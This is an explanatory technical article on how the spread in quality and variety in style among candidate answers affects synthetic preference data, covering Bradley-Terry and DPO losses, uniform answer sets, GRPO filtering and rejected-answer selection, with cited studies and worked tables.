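# Response diversity in synthetic preference data: spread in quality and variety in style

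## What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Synthetic preference data consist of prompts, each with two or more answers written by language models and ranked by a model or a fixed rule. Developers use them late in a chatbot's development, once it can follow instructions, to shift it toward answers that people (or a stand-in for people) prefer. Some developers first use the data to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Others train the chatbot directly on the ranked answers. Human rankings came first, but they are expensive, especially in expert domains, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

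What a reward model learns depends on how the answers to one prompt differ from each other. A pair of equally good answers provides almost no information about quality. If the better answer also has a distinctive style, the model may learn to reward the style instead of the quality.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

An example prompt is "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the trip?" One or more language models, called generators, write four candidate answers, which form the candidate set. A judge then scores each candidate. The judge can be a person or a program that checks the result, but for synthetic data it is usually another large language model with written grading instructions. The four answers below and their scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented.

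| Candidate | Text | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty, right | Great question! The trip takes 1 hour and 25 minutes. Safe travels! | 4.75 |
| Plain, right | 1 hour 25 minutes. | 4.5 |
| Chatty, wrong | Great question! The trip takes 1 hour and 35 minutes. Safe travels! | 2.25 |
| Plain, wrong | 1 hour 35 minutes. | 2 |

The dataset builder uses the scores to form a preference pair. The top answer becomes the chosen answer, and one of the others becomes the rejected answer. If the builder picks the rejected answer at random, then one time in three the chatty right answer is paired with the plain right answer, and the label reflects only the judge's mild preference for friendliness. In the other two cases, the label reflects, at least in part, that the chosen answer got the arithmetic right.

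Labels in real datasets are similarly noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 percent of the pairs. They suspect that some of the original choices were arbitrary or were between nearly identical answers. The reward model can also be wrong, so the figure measures its agreement with the labels, not the labels' accuracy. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because syntax errors are easy to spot.

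### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer where it used to put out probabilities for the next word. Call that number r(x, y), with x for the prompt and y for the answer. To train it on pairs, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

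P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, averaged over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

| Score difference | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Pull on the difference |
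|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly a training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The effect is strong when the reward model scores the two answers about equally. At a difference of 3, the model already ranks the pair confidently and correctly, so training changes little. At −3, it ranks the pair confidently but wrongly, the loss is about 3.05, and the slope is 0.95.

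These differences are the reward model's current estimates, not the quality gap, which is the real difference in quality between the two answers. A pair of equally good answers also starts at a difference of 0 and gets the strong pull. But if the judge has no basis for choosing between them, the label is random. Across many such pairs, the pulls in each direction cancel, and no reward model can bring the average loss on them below 0.69. If the true difference is 3, the judge picks the better answer about 95 times in 100, so the pulls mostly agree and the average loss can fall to about 0.19. If the judge consistently prefers friendly openings, however, its labels on equally good answers aren't random, and the pulls teach the reward model the same preference.

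The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. It is the same whether the answers to the train question score 1 and 4 or 101 and 104. More generally, adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues state in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this freedom for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Before the next stage of training, the team shifted all the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

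A reward model can learn about quality only from differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a dataset has superb answers to half of its prompts and dreadful answers to the other half, with no difference in quality among the answers to any one prompt. Quality varies enormously across the dataset, but the loss never compares a superb answer with a dreadful one, so the model learns nothing about quality. When the answers to a prompt do differ, what the model learns from them carries over to other prompts, because the same parameters score them all.

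### Direct preference optimization

In the older procedure, developers use the reward model to improve another model, the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty with strength β keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains the policy π on the pairs with this loss, in which π_ref is the reference model:

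−log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] ).

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score r(x, y) replaced by β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model did. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. For any reward function, there is a known formula for the policy that best trades reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Solving that formula for the reward gives β log (π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is practically impossible to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

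DPO learns a reward from the same pairs as a reward model does, and bad pairs hurt it for the same reasons. At the first step, the policy and reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, a typical value, moving a pair to a reward difference of 1 means making the chosen answer about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one. Over an answer of 200 tokens (the word pieces a language model writes one by one), this takes a rise of only about 5 percent in the probability of each token. Small gains per token therefore add up over a long answer, and a common variant of the loss divides each term by the answer's length.

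DPO needs no fresh answers during training, so the pairs can come from any source. An answer the policy itself wrote is on-policy, and one from another model is off-policy. Reinforcement learning on fresh answers has not replaced DPO. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*: DPO costs little, it is useful where no program can check an answer, and it provides a better starting point for later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

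### Where the candidates come from

In early work on human feedback, the candidates tended to be several samples from one model. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues drew four continuations or summaries from a single model and asked a person to pick the best. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, which they attributed partly to the similarity of outputs from a single policy. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a broader mixture of summaries of each Reddit post, taken from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the human-written reference. The InstructGPT team went back to drawing mostly on its own fine-tuned models, but had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt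 and trained on every pair in the ranking, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for synthetic preference data. The dataset has 63,967 prompts, and for each one, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote one answer each. GPT-4 read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. The pool deliberately included several sizes from the same model series, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat, so that the same writing style would appear at several levels of quality and not give the label away.

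In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) adapted the design for an openly documented family of chat models. They put newer models into the pool, still drew four per prompt, and had GPT-4o rate the answers on the same four aspects. They used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen answer and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one, as in the train example above. They also added pairs in which one answer came from the model about to be trained with DPO, and found that adding these on-policy answers gave better benchmark results than using off-policy answers alone. The final set for their 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs.

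Pools have since grown, and Melikidze and colleagues use 30 open models from 12 families. A cheaper method has also appeared, which uses two fixed generators and no judge. The data behind Olmo 3, a later open model family, include pairs made both ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models for 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one. Sampling from a single model also continues. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists well-known safety datasets built this way, including BeaverTails, whose answers came from one 7-billion-parameter model.

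### Spread in quality, variety in style

People who say that a candidate set should be diverse may mean that its answers should differ in quality or that they should differ in style. Curci and colleagues formalize this distinction by sorting the properties of an answer into features the policy should learn to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and features it should neither favor nor avoid, such as formatting, length and stock phrases. The preference label should depend only on the first group.

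The train answers show how independent the two are. The two plain answers, "1 hour 25 minutes" and "1 hour 35 minutes", have the same style and differ by a single digit, yet the quality gap between them is as wide as this prompt allows. The two right answers, one plain and one chatty, contain twelve distinct words against the plain pair's five, so a count of distinct words would rate them the more diverse pair. But they don't differ in quality, so a reward model can learn from them only whether the judge likes a greeting.

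The builder partly decides which differences count as quality and which count as style. If the prompt had asked only for the duration, "Safe travels!" would be a fault, and the judge would be right to mark it down. Length is harder to classify, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needed.

Procedures for building such data try to meet two requirements. The first is a real difference in quality between the answers to each prompt, which can be missing when every answer is excellent. *Olmo 3* (2025) updated the UltraFeedback recipe with a newer judge and newer generators, but models trained on the new data averaged 55.4 on the paper's benchmarks, against 55.5 with the older data. The paper suggests this may be because the new generators were all too good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

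The second requirement is that style should not reveal which answer won. Curci and colleagues measure this by guessing the winner of every pair from one style feature alone, such as a complimentary opening, and tossing a coin whenever both answers have the feature or both lack it. Half of the guesses should be correct. Style can still vary freely. For example, four pairs from the train set put a right answer against a wrong one. In two of them both answers have the same style, so the guess is a coin toss. The chatty answer wins one of the remaining pairs and the plain answer wins the other, so the guesses are right half of the time. If the builder had kept only the chatty right answer and the plain wrong one, and had done the same for every other prompt, guessing from the compliment would be right every time. A reward model could then fit all the labels without being able to subtract 14:40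 from 16:05.

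## Why the answers to one prompt are often all good or all bad

A dataset builder who samples four answers to a prompt needs some of them to be better than others, but often all four are good because the model can do the task, or all four are bad because it can't. Such a candidate set is uniform, meaning that no pair in it has a clear quality gap. Uniform sets are more common than you would expect from a generator's average quality, mainly because prompts differ so much in difficulty.

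### The chance of a uniform set

Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that each of K answers is good with probability p, independently of the others. Then all of them are good with probability p^K and all are bad with probability (1 − p)^K, so the set is uniform with probability

p^K + (1 − p)^K.

For four answers and p = 0.5, this comes to 12.5 percent, split evenly between all-good and all-bad sets. It rises to 65.6 percent at both p = 0.9, where almost every such set is all good, and p = 0.1, where almost every one is all bad.

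Even a mixed set may not give a useful pair. If the builder picks the rejected answer at random, as in the train example, a set of three good answers and one bad one gives a good-bad pair only one time in three. At p = 0.9, 34.4 percent of prompts have a mixed set, but only 13.3 percent of all prompts give a good-bad pair. At p = 0.5, the figures are 87.5 and 58.3 percent.

Larger sets don't help much when p is close to 0 or 1. In a reinforcement learning example from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each grade-school math question eight times. With one prompt format, only 0.08 percent of its answers were correct, which makes 99.4 percent of the groups of eight entirely wrong. A different format raised the success rate to 18.3 percent, enough for 80 percent of groups to be mixed. Both group percentages match the formula with a single p for all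 questions, which is an optimistic assumption because some questions are much harder than others.

### Prompts differ in difficulty

To see what differences in difficulty do, let p vary from prompt to prompt according to the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. This is a U-shaped curve between 0 and 1, with many prompts that the model nearly always fails, many that it nearly always gets right, and fewer in the middle. Its average is one half, so half of all answers are still good. But the chance of four good answers is now the average of p⁴ over all prompts, which is

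(1/2 · 3/2 · 5/2 · 7/2) / (1 · 2 · 3 · 4) = 27.3 percent.

Four bad answers are as likely as four good ones, and together these two cases make up 54.7 percent of sets. With sixteen answers per prompt, 28.0 percent of sets are still all good or all bad. If every prompt had a 0.5 chance of producing a good answer, only 12.5 percent of four-answer sets would be all good or all bad.

The answers to one prompt are often all good or all bad because much of the variation in quality is between prompts, and sampling more answers to each prompt doesn't change that. If a good answer counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the variance over all answers is 0.25. When every prompt has p = 0.5, all of this variance is among answers to the same prompt, and the uniform rate falls geometrically as K grows. In the Beta example, exactly half of the variance comes from differences in p between prompts. For large K the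 uniform rate is about 2/√(πK), so the builder needs four times as many answers per prompt to halve it.

The difficulty of real problems follows roughly this pattern. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. The last row of the table gives their estimates. When they drew groups directly from the recorded attempts, without the formula, they got nearly the same rates, 59 percent for groups of four answers and 43 percent for groups of eight.

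| Share of uniform sets | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at p = 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| Every prompt at p = 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| p follows Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 54.7% | 39.3% | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| Big-Math, Bay and Yearick | 59% | 44% | 32% | 17% |

Llama solved 7.2 percent of the Big-Math problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0 percent on none. Bay and Yearick count these 11.2 percent as uniform at any sample size. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead attribute most uniform groups to drawing too few samples. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter math model partway through reinforcement learning, and the share of prompts with only correct answers fell from 35.3 percent at four samples to 10.2 percent at 256. So wrong answers to compare with the right ones often exist, but finding them for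 another quarter of the prompts took 64 times as many samples. Some problems stay uniform even at 512 attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) lists 190 from the MATH benchmark that a model of the same size got either always right or always wrong.

If a model answers a prompt well with probability p, it needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples to produce at least one good and one bad answer, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is 3 samples at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and about 100 at p = 0.01.

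When the generator is strong for the task, most sets of answers to one prompt are uniform, meaning all right or all wrong. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) had five Qwen3 models answer each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, about five times. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 86 percent of sets were all right and 5 percent all wrong. Depending on the model, 87 to 96 percent of sets were uniform. These figures come from the paper's averages of the lowest and highest accuracy within each set. The average lowest accuracy is the share of sets that were all right, and the average highest is the share with at least one right answer. The figures are approximate because some answers failed to parse.

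The 4-billion-parameter model got 91 percent of its answers right, and 91 percent of its sets of answers were either all right or all wrong. If every question had been equally hard, only about 62 percent of the sets would have been. These figures imply that differences between questions accounted for at least about two thirds of the variance in correctness.

Sorting answers into good and bad ignores differences within each group, such as how clear two correct explanations are or how far two wrong proofs get before the mistake. A set that is all good or all bad may therefore still contain a pair worth using, if the judge can detect the difference. How often such sets occur also depends on where the builder sets the pass mark. Essays have no natural pass mark, and a stricter one turns some all-good sets into mixed sets and some mixed sets into all-bad ones.

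### Why samples resemble each other

Independent samples from one model all come from the same distribution. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into a chatbot, narrows that distribution. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next tokens available to a model at each step. In the Llama models they studied, post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2, so that nearly every answer opened the same way.

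The opening also affects the rest of the answer. When Yang and colleagues began a base model's answer with a few words in a chatbot's style, it too had fewer choices for how to continue. They suspect that stock words such as "Sure" lead to a narrow range of continuations that the base model had already learned.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect on complete answers. They took versions of the open model Olmo 3 from each stage of post-training and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. They then estimated how many effectively different answers each batch contained, based on how similar the answers were in meaning. The estimate was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models, with only 1.3 for the finished models on GSM8K. The wording stayed as varied or became more varied, so a count of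 distinct words would have missed the change.

How much diversity the models lost at each stage depended on their training data. One line of models learned from reasoning traces written by two teacher models. It lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity while training on these traces and another 4 percent during DPO. Another line, trained on broader data, lost 38 percent in the first stage and 23 percent during DPO.

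Part of this loss of diversity is the removal of mistakes, and the rest is narrowing among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at correct answers alone. Narrowing accounted for 38 percent of the lost diversity on a set of short Python tasks and 83 percent on a test of following formatting instructions. Both effects hurt preference data. Fewer mistakes mean more sets in which every answer is good. Narrowing among correct answers doesn't change any quality gap, but it leaves the builder with near-duplicates to pair.

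Prompts with many acceptable answers have the same problem. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for things like a riddle or a car recommendation, ten times per prompt. They counted two answers as distinct only if a user who had seen one would gain from seeing the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models often gave more distinct answers than larger ones in the same family. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.74, compared with 3.20 for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

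Training for reward alone can make the answers even less varied. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 travel recommendations from a model trained that way, and the model kept naming the same city. Neither result measures how often the answers to a prompt are all good or all bad, since ten different riddles can be equally good. But both suggest that a builder who only resamples a post-trained model will mostly get the same answer.

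Drawing the four answers from four different models helps less than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how it measured similarity. They found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt exceeded its similarity threshold. Even so, when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

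The spread in quality depends on whether the models fail on the same prompts. If four generators each answer 90 percent of prompts well and their failures are independent, 65.6 percent of sets are uniform, the same as for one model with p = 0.9. If all four fail on the same tenth of the prompts, every set is uniform. Real pools presumably fall in between, which may be why newer and stronger generators brought *Olmo 3* no gain over the older preference data.

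### What a near tie costs

A set of similarly good or bad answers does no harm if the builder leaves it out. But the usual procedure always picks a winner, so a pair the judge scores 4.75 and 4.5 enters the dataset with the same kind of label as a pair scored 4.75 and 2. Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the DPO loss takes the size of the gap into account.

Random labels on near ties cancel out on average, but in a finite dataset they leave noise, and each of these pairs takes as much compute to generate and train on as a useful one. A judge's preference for a style doesn't cancel out, even on average. If the judge picks the friendlier of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the reward model that best fits these pairs scores the friendlier answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. On a prompt where the policy's answers are already all correct, those 0.4 points may be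 the only reward left to gain.

It is less clear how much near ties hurt in practice. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) cite earlier findings that pairs of very similar answers harm DPO and that models learn better from pairs with a wide quality gap. But they found a different pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10 to 50 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs. Choosing the pairs with the highest combined quality worked better than choosing those with the widest gap or the least similar answers, except when they kept half of the data. A wide gap seems to help little when both answers are poor.

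### How reinforcement learning deals with uniform groups

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning on math and code. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy answers each prompt several times and a checker gives each answer a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more probable, and those with a negative result become less probable. If all the rewards are identical, every difference from the average is exactly zero and the prompt contributes no gradient.

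Bay and Yearick proved that, with right-or-wrong rewards and k correct answers in a group of G, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, this expression equals 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single correct answer. It equals 0 when the answers are all correct or all wrong, so GRPO skips that group. In a preference dataset where every group must have a winner, the same group still becomes a training example.

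In one training run in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share of groups with no gradient peaked at 85 percent. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers keeps growing as the policy improves. The system therefore discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This change, the last of several, raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

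*Olmo 3* describes a similar filter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers also removed easy prompts before training. They generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped every prompt that the model solved more than 62.5 percent of the time, or at least six times out of eight.

*Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that filtering required up to three to nine times as many samples to fill each batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with the filter did worse than the run without it.

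Discarding uniform groups also leaves mostly prompts of middling difficulty. In the Beta example, 41 percent of all prompts have a success rate below 10 percent or above 90 percent, but only 11 percent of the prompts that give a mixed set of four answers do. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model that never trains on the prompts it fails won't learn to solve them.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows mathematically that, on the hard prompts that survive, the filter also increases the average weight of wrong answers far more than that of right ones. A rare correct answer nearly always sits in a mixed group, so filtering hardly changes its average weight. Wrong answers mostly sit in all-wrong groups, where they have zero weight, so removing those groups greatly raises the average weight of the wrong answers that remain. The policy then learns mainly to avoid the mistakes it happened to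 make. Anyone who drops uniform sets when building preference data can expect the same shift in difficulty, and the resulting reward model will be trained on few comparisons from the hardest prompts.

Filters like these look for identical rewards, which works when a checker returns only right or wrong. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's developers used a judge that gives a score between 0 and 1, and such scores rarely tie. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robots, includes a control that added random numbers to the rewards. Groups in which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed then usually passed the filter, although they contributed only noise. Noise in a judge's scores can likewise prevent a filter from detecting sets of answers that are all good or all bad.

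### Measuring the uniform rate on a pilot batch

A builder can estimate the uniform rate before paying for a full dataset. A few hundred prompts are enough. With 400, the margin of error on a rate near one half is about five percentage points. The candidates should come from the generators and settings planned for the full run, and the prompts should cover every domain in the dataset. Rates differ widely between domains, so each domain should be counted separately. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which the share of groups without a gradient varied drastically between tasks.

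The judge then scores every answer several times without access to its earlier scores. If it reads the answers side by side, their order should change each time. The judge's noise, expressed as a standard deviation s, is the spread of the repeated scores for one answer, averaged over many answers.

Because of this noise, even four equally good answers will get different scores. If the noise is roughly normal and each score is the average of m judgments, the highest and lowest of these four scores will differ by less than 3.63 × s/√m in 95 percent of cases, where s is the standard deviation of a single judgment. With s = 0.5 on a five-point scale, this threshold is 1.8 points for a single judgment and 0.9 for the average of four. For sets of eight answers, the factor is 4.29. A set counts as uniform if the gap between its highest and lowest scores is below the threshold. Some of these sets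 will contain a small real difference, but the judge can't detect it reliably.

Repeated judging reveals only random error. A judge that always scores friendly openings higher shows no spread across repeats, so it looks perfectly reliable despite its bias. The builder should therefore compare the judge's scores with an answer key, unit tests or human ratings on part of the pilot batch.

The dataset builder should count all-good and all-bad sets separately, because all-good sets lack a worse answer and all-bad sets lack a better one. For tasks with a checkable result, the checker determines whether a set is all good or all bad. For other tasks, the builder needs to write down what counts as an acceptable answer before seeing the scores. Sets in which every answer is borderline belong in a third group, because otherwise a few tenths of a point would determine whether they count as good or bad.

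The builder can then use the formula to help judge whether more samples would solve the problem, by computing p^K + (1 − p)^K with p as the share of good answers in the whole pilot. If the measured rate of prompts with all good or all bad answers is far higher than this, most of the variation lies between prompts, and extra answers from the same generator will help only slowly.

A second set of answers to the same prompts tests this. In the Beta example, a prompt whose first four answers were all good gives four more good ones only 72 percent of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 prompts that a model was slow to learn. In groups of eight answers, these prompts gave a mixed group at only about two steps per training run on average, but every one did so at least once over five runs. One small set per prompt is enough to estimate the rate for a batch,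 but it is weak grounds for dropping a particular prompt.

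## Widening the spread with more samples and weaker models

A set of equally good answers needs a worse one, which is easy to get because almost any model can write it and nobody has to know the right answer first. The simplest way is to draw more samples from the same generator and keep only the best and worst.

### Best against worst

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used this method to train reward models. They first trained a preference model on existing human comparisons. They then sampled 64 answers to each new prompt from the policy and ran a tournament, judged by the preference model, to find the best and the worst. Finally, they trained a second reward model on these pairs, mixed half and half with the human comparisons.

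On summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on human comparisons alone agreed with held-out human choices 70.9 percent of the time. Adding machine-labelled pairs of the best and worst samples raised this to 72.5 percent. Adding pairs of ordinary samples instead lowered it to 70.2 percent, and pairing the best sample with a random one lowered it to 69.5 percent. Pace and colleagues attribute the difference to label noise. The preference model often misorders two ordinary samples, but it rarely misorders the best and worst of a large set.

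Drawing more samples widens the gap between the best and worst scores slowly. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gap averages 1.1σ for two samples, 2.3σ for five, 4.7σ for 64 and 5.5σ for 200. Going from five samples to 200 therefore takes 40 times as many samples and makes the gap 2.4 times as wide. σ also varies from prompt to prompt. Where every answer is about equally good, most of σ is noise in the judge's scores, so extra samples widen the gap mainly by including more extreme scoring errors.

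This also limits the guarantee that Pace and colleagues prove. They show that if the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the best-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The last step of the proof assumes that the policy can write two answers whose order is beyond doubt. On a prompt where good judges would split 60 to 40 on even the clearest possible pair, the same argument gives only 0.6 − 2ε, which is 0.4 when ε is 0.1. The builder should therefore drop pairs that the preference model is unsure about. This filter further improved Pace and colleagues' reward model.

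### Which of many samples to reject

For DPO, the worst answer becomes a poor choice of rejected answer once many answers are sampled per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model and trained on the best-worst pairs. It tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, was 45.2 percent with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

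To find a better rank, they drew 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores. They then trained separate policies on pairs taken from different positions in the score distribution. The table shows the corrected win rates, in percent, when the chosen answer was the best of the 200. The two "base" columns are for models that the team itself had fine-tuned on chat data.

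| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| No DPO | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |

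All four models did best when the rejected answer scored two standard deviations below the mean, which is roughly the fifth-worst of 200 answers if scores are normally distributed. For the Llama instruct model, an average answer worked almost as well, which suggests that the exact rank matters less than avoiding both ends of the score range. That model learned very little when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one.

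Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss but worse policies than pairing it with the fifth worst, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue that the minimum of a large sample is an outlier, and that such a wide score difference saturates the loss, so the pair no longer contributes much gradient. The argument is a little loose, because the DPO loss uses the policy's implicit reward, not the reward model's score, and the implicit reward starts at zero for every pair. But if the worst answer is garbled or breaks off halfway, the policy can separate the pair within a few steps by avoiding something it almost never wrote, and the gradient then shrinks.

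Selection may also play a part. The answer with the lowest of 200 scores is bad, misjudged by the reward model, or both. If error accounts for half of the variance in a prompt's scores, then on average it also accounts for half of the lowest score's distance from the mean.

Xiao and colleagues use a practical recipe that takes the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. The worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is inside the range that worked well. With this rule, win rates mostly kept rising as the number of samples grew to 200. Pace and colleagues saw no decline from using the worst of 64, but they were training a reward model and didn't try larger sets.

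These positions are all relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so if the generator always answers a prompt well, even the answer two standard deviations below the mean is good.

### Asking for different answers

Another easy option is to make the samples less alike. The builder can raise the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, or show the model its earlier answer and ask for a different one. Li and Khashabi tried both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 60,000 prompts, they collected four answers, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained Llama on the pairs with DPO.

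Temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 led to corrected win rates of 26.9, 26.8 and 26.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Asking for different answers led to 21.4 percent, below the 24.4 percent the model scored before any training. The average reward of the answers also dropped, and when Li and Khashabi read them, they found most were different but worse.

Asking for something different can spoil several answers in a set, so that even the best one, which becomes the chosen answer, is mediocre. This may be why worse answers didn't help, even though a set of all good answers lacks a worse one. Li and Khashabi report the average reward but not the gap within each set, so it is unclear whether the spread in quality widened.

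The paper's own method, SimpleMix, worked better. It draws half of the data from the model being trained and half from the pool of models behind UltraFeedback. It reached 29.4 percent, against 27.3 for the model's own answers alone and 27.9 for the pool's alone. With a different starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the figures were 20.6, 15.2 and 14.2 percent.

The reward model also scored the mixed answers far higher than the ones sampled for diversity, so the result doesn't show that diversity helps by itself. Part of the benefit seems to come from the sources' different strengths. Training Llama on its own answers gave better results in coding (by 7.0 points) and math (by 5.7 points), while training it on the pool's answers gave better results in creative writing and personal recommendations (by about 3 points each).

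### A weak model in every set

If strong generators rarely write bad answers, the builder can add a weaker one that does. Olmo 3's developers turned to this approach after a newer judge and newer generators had brought no gain over their older preference data. The average score was nearly unchanged, but six of the nine benchmark scores had fallen, including the one for following precise formatting instructions, which dropped from 84.5 to 80.8. A jump from 35.2 to 47.5 on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers, had kept the average up.

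The developers suspected that there was too little contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so they made two changes to lower the quality of the rejected answer. They required every candidate set to include answers from weaker models, and they always used the lowest-scoring answer in the set as the rejected one.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None, before DPO | 51.9 |
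| Older data | 55.5 |
| New judge and new generators | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models in every set | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 |

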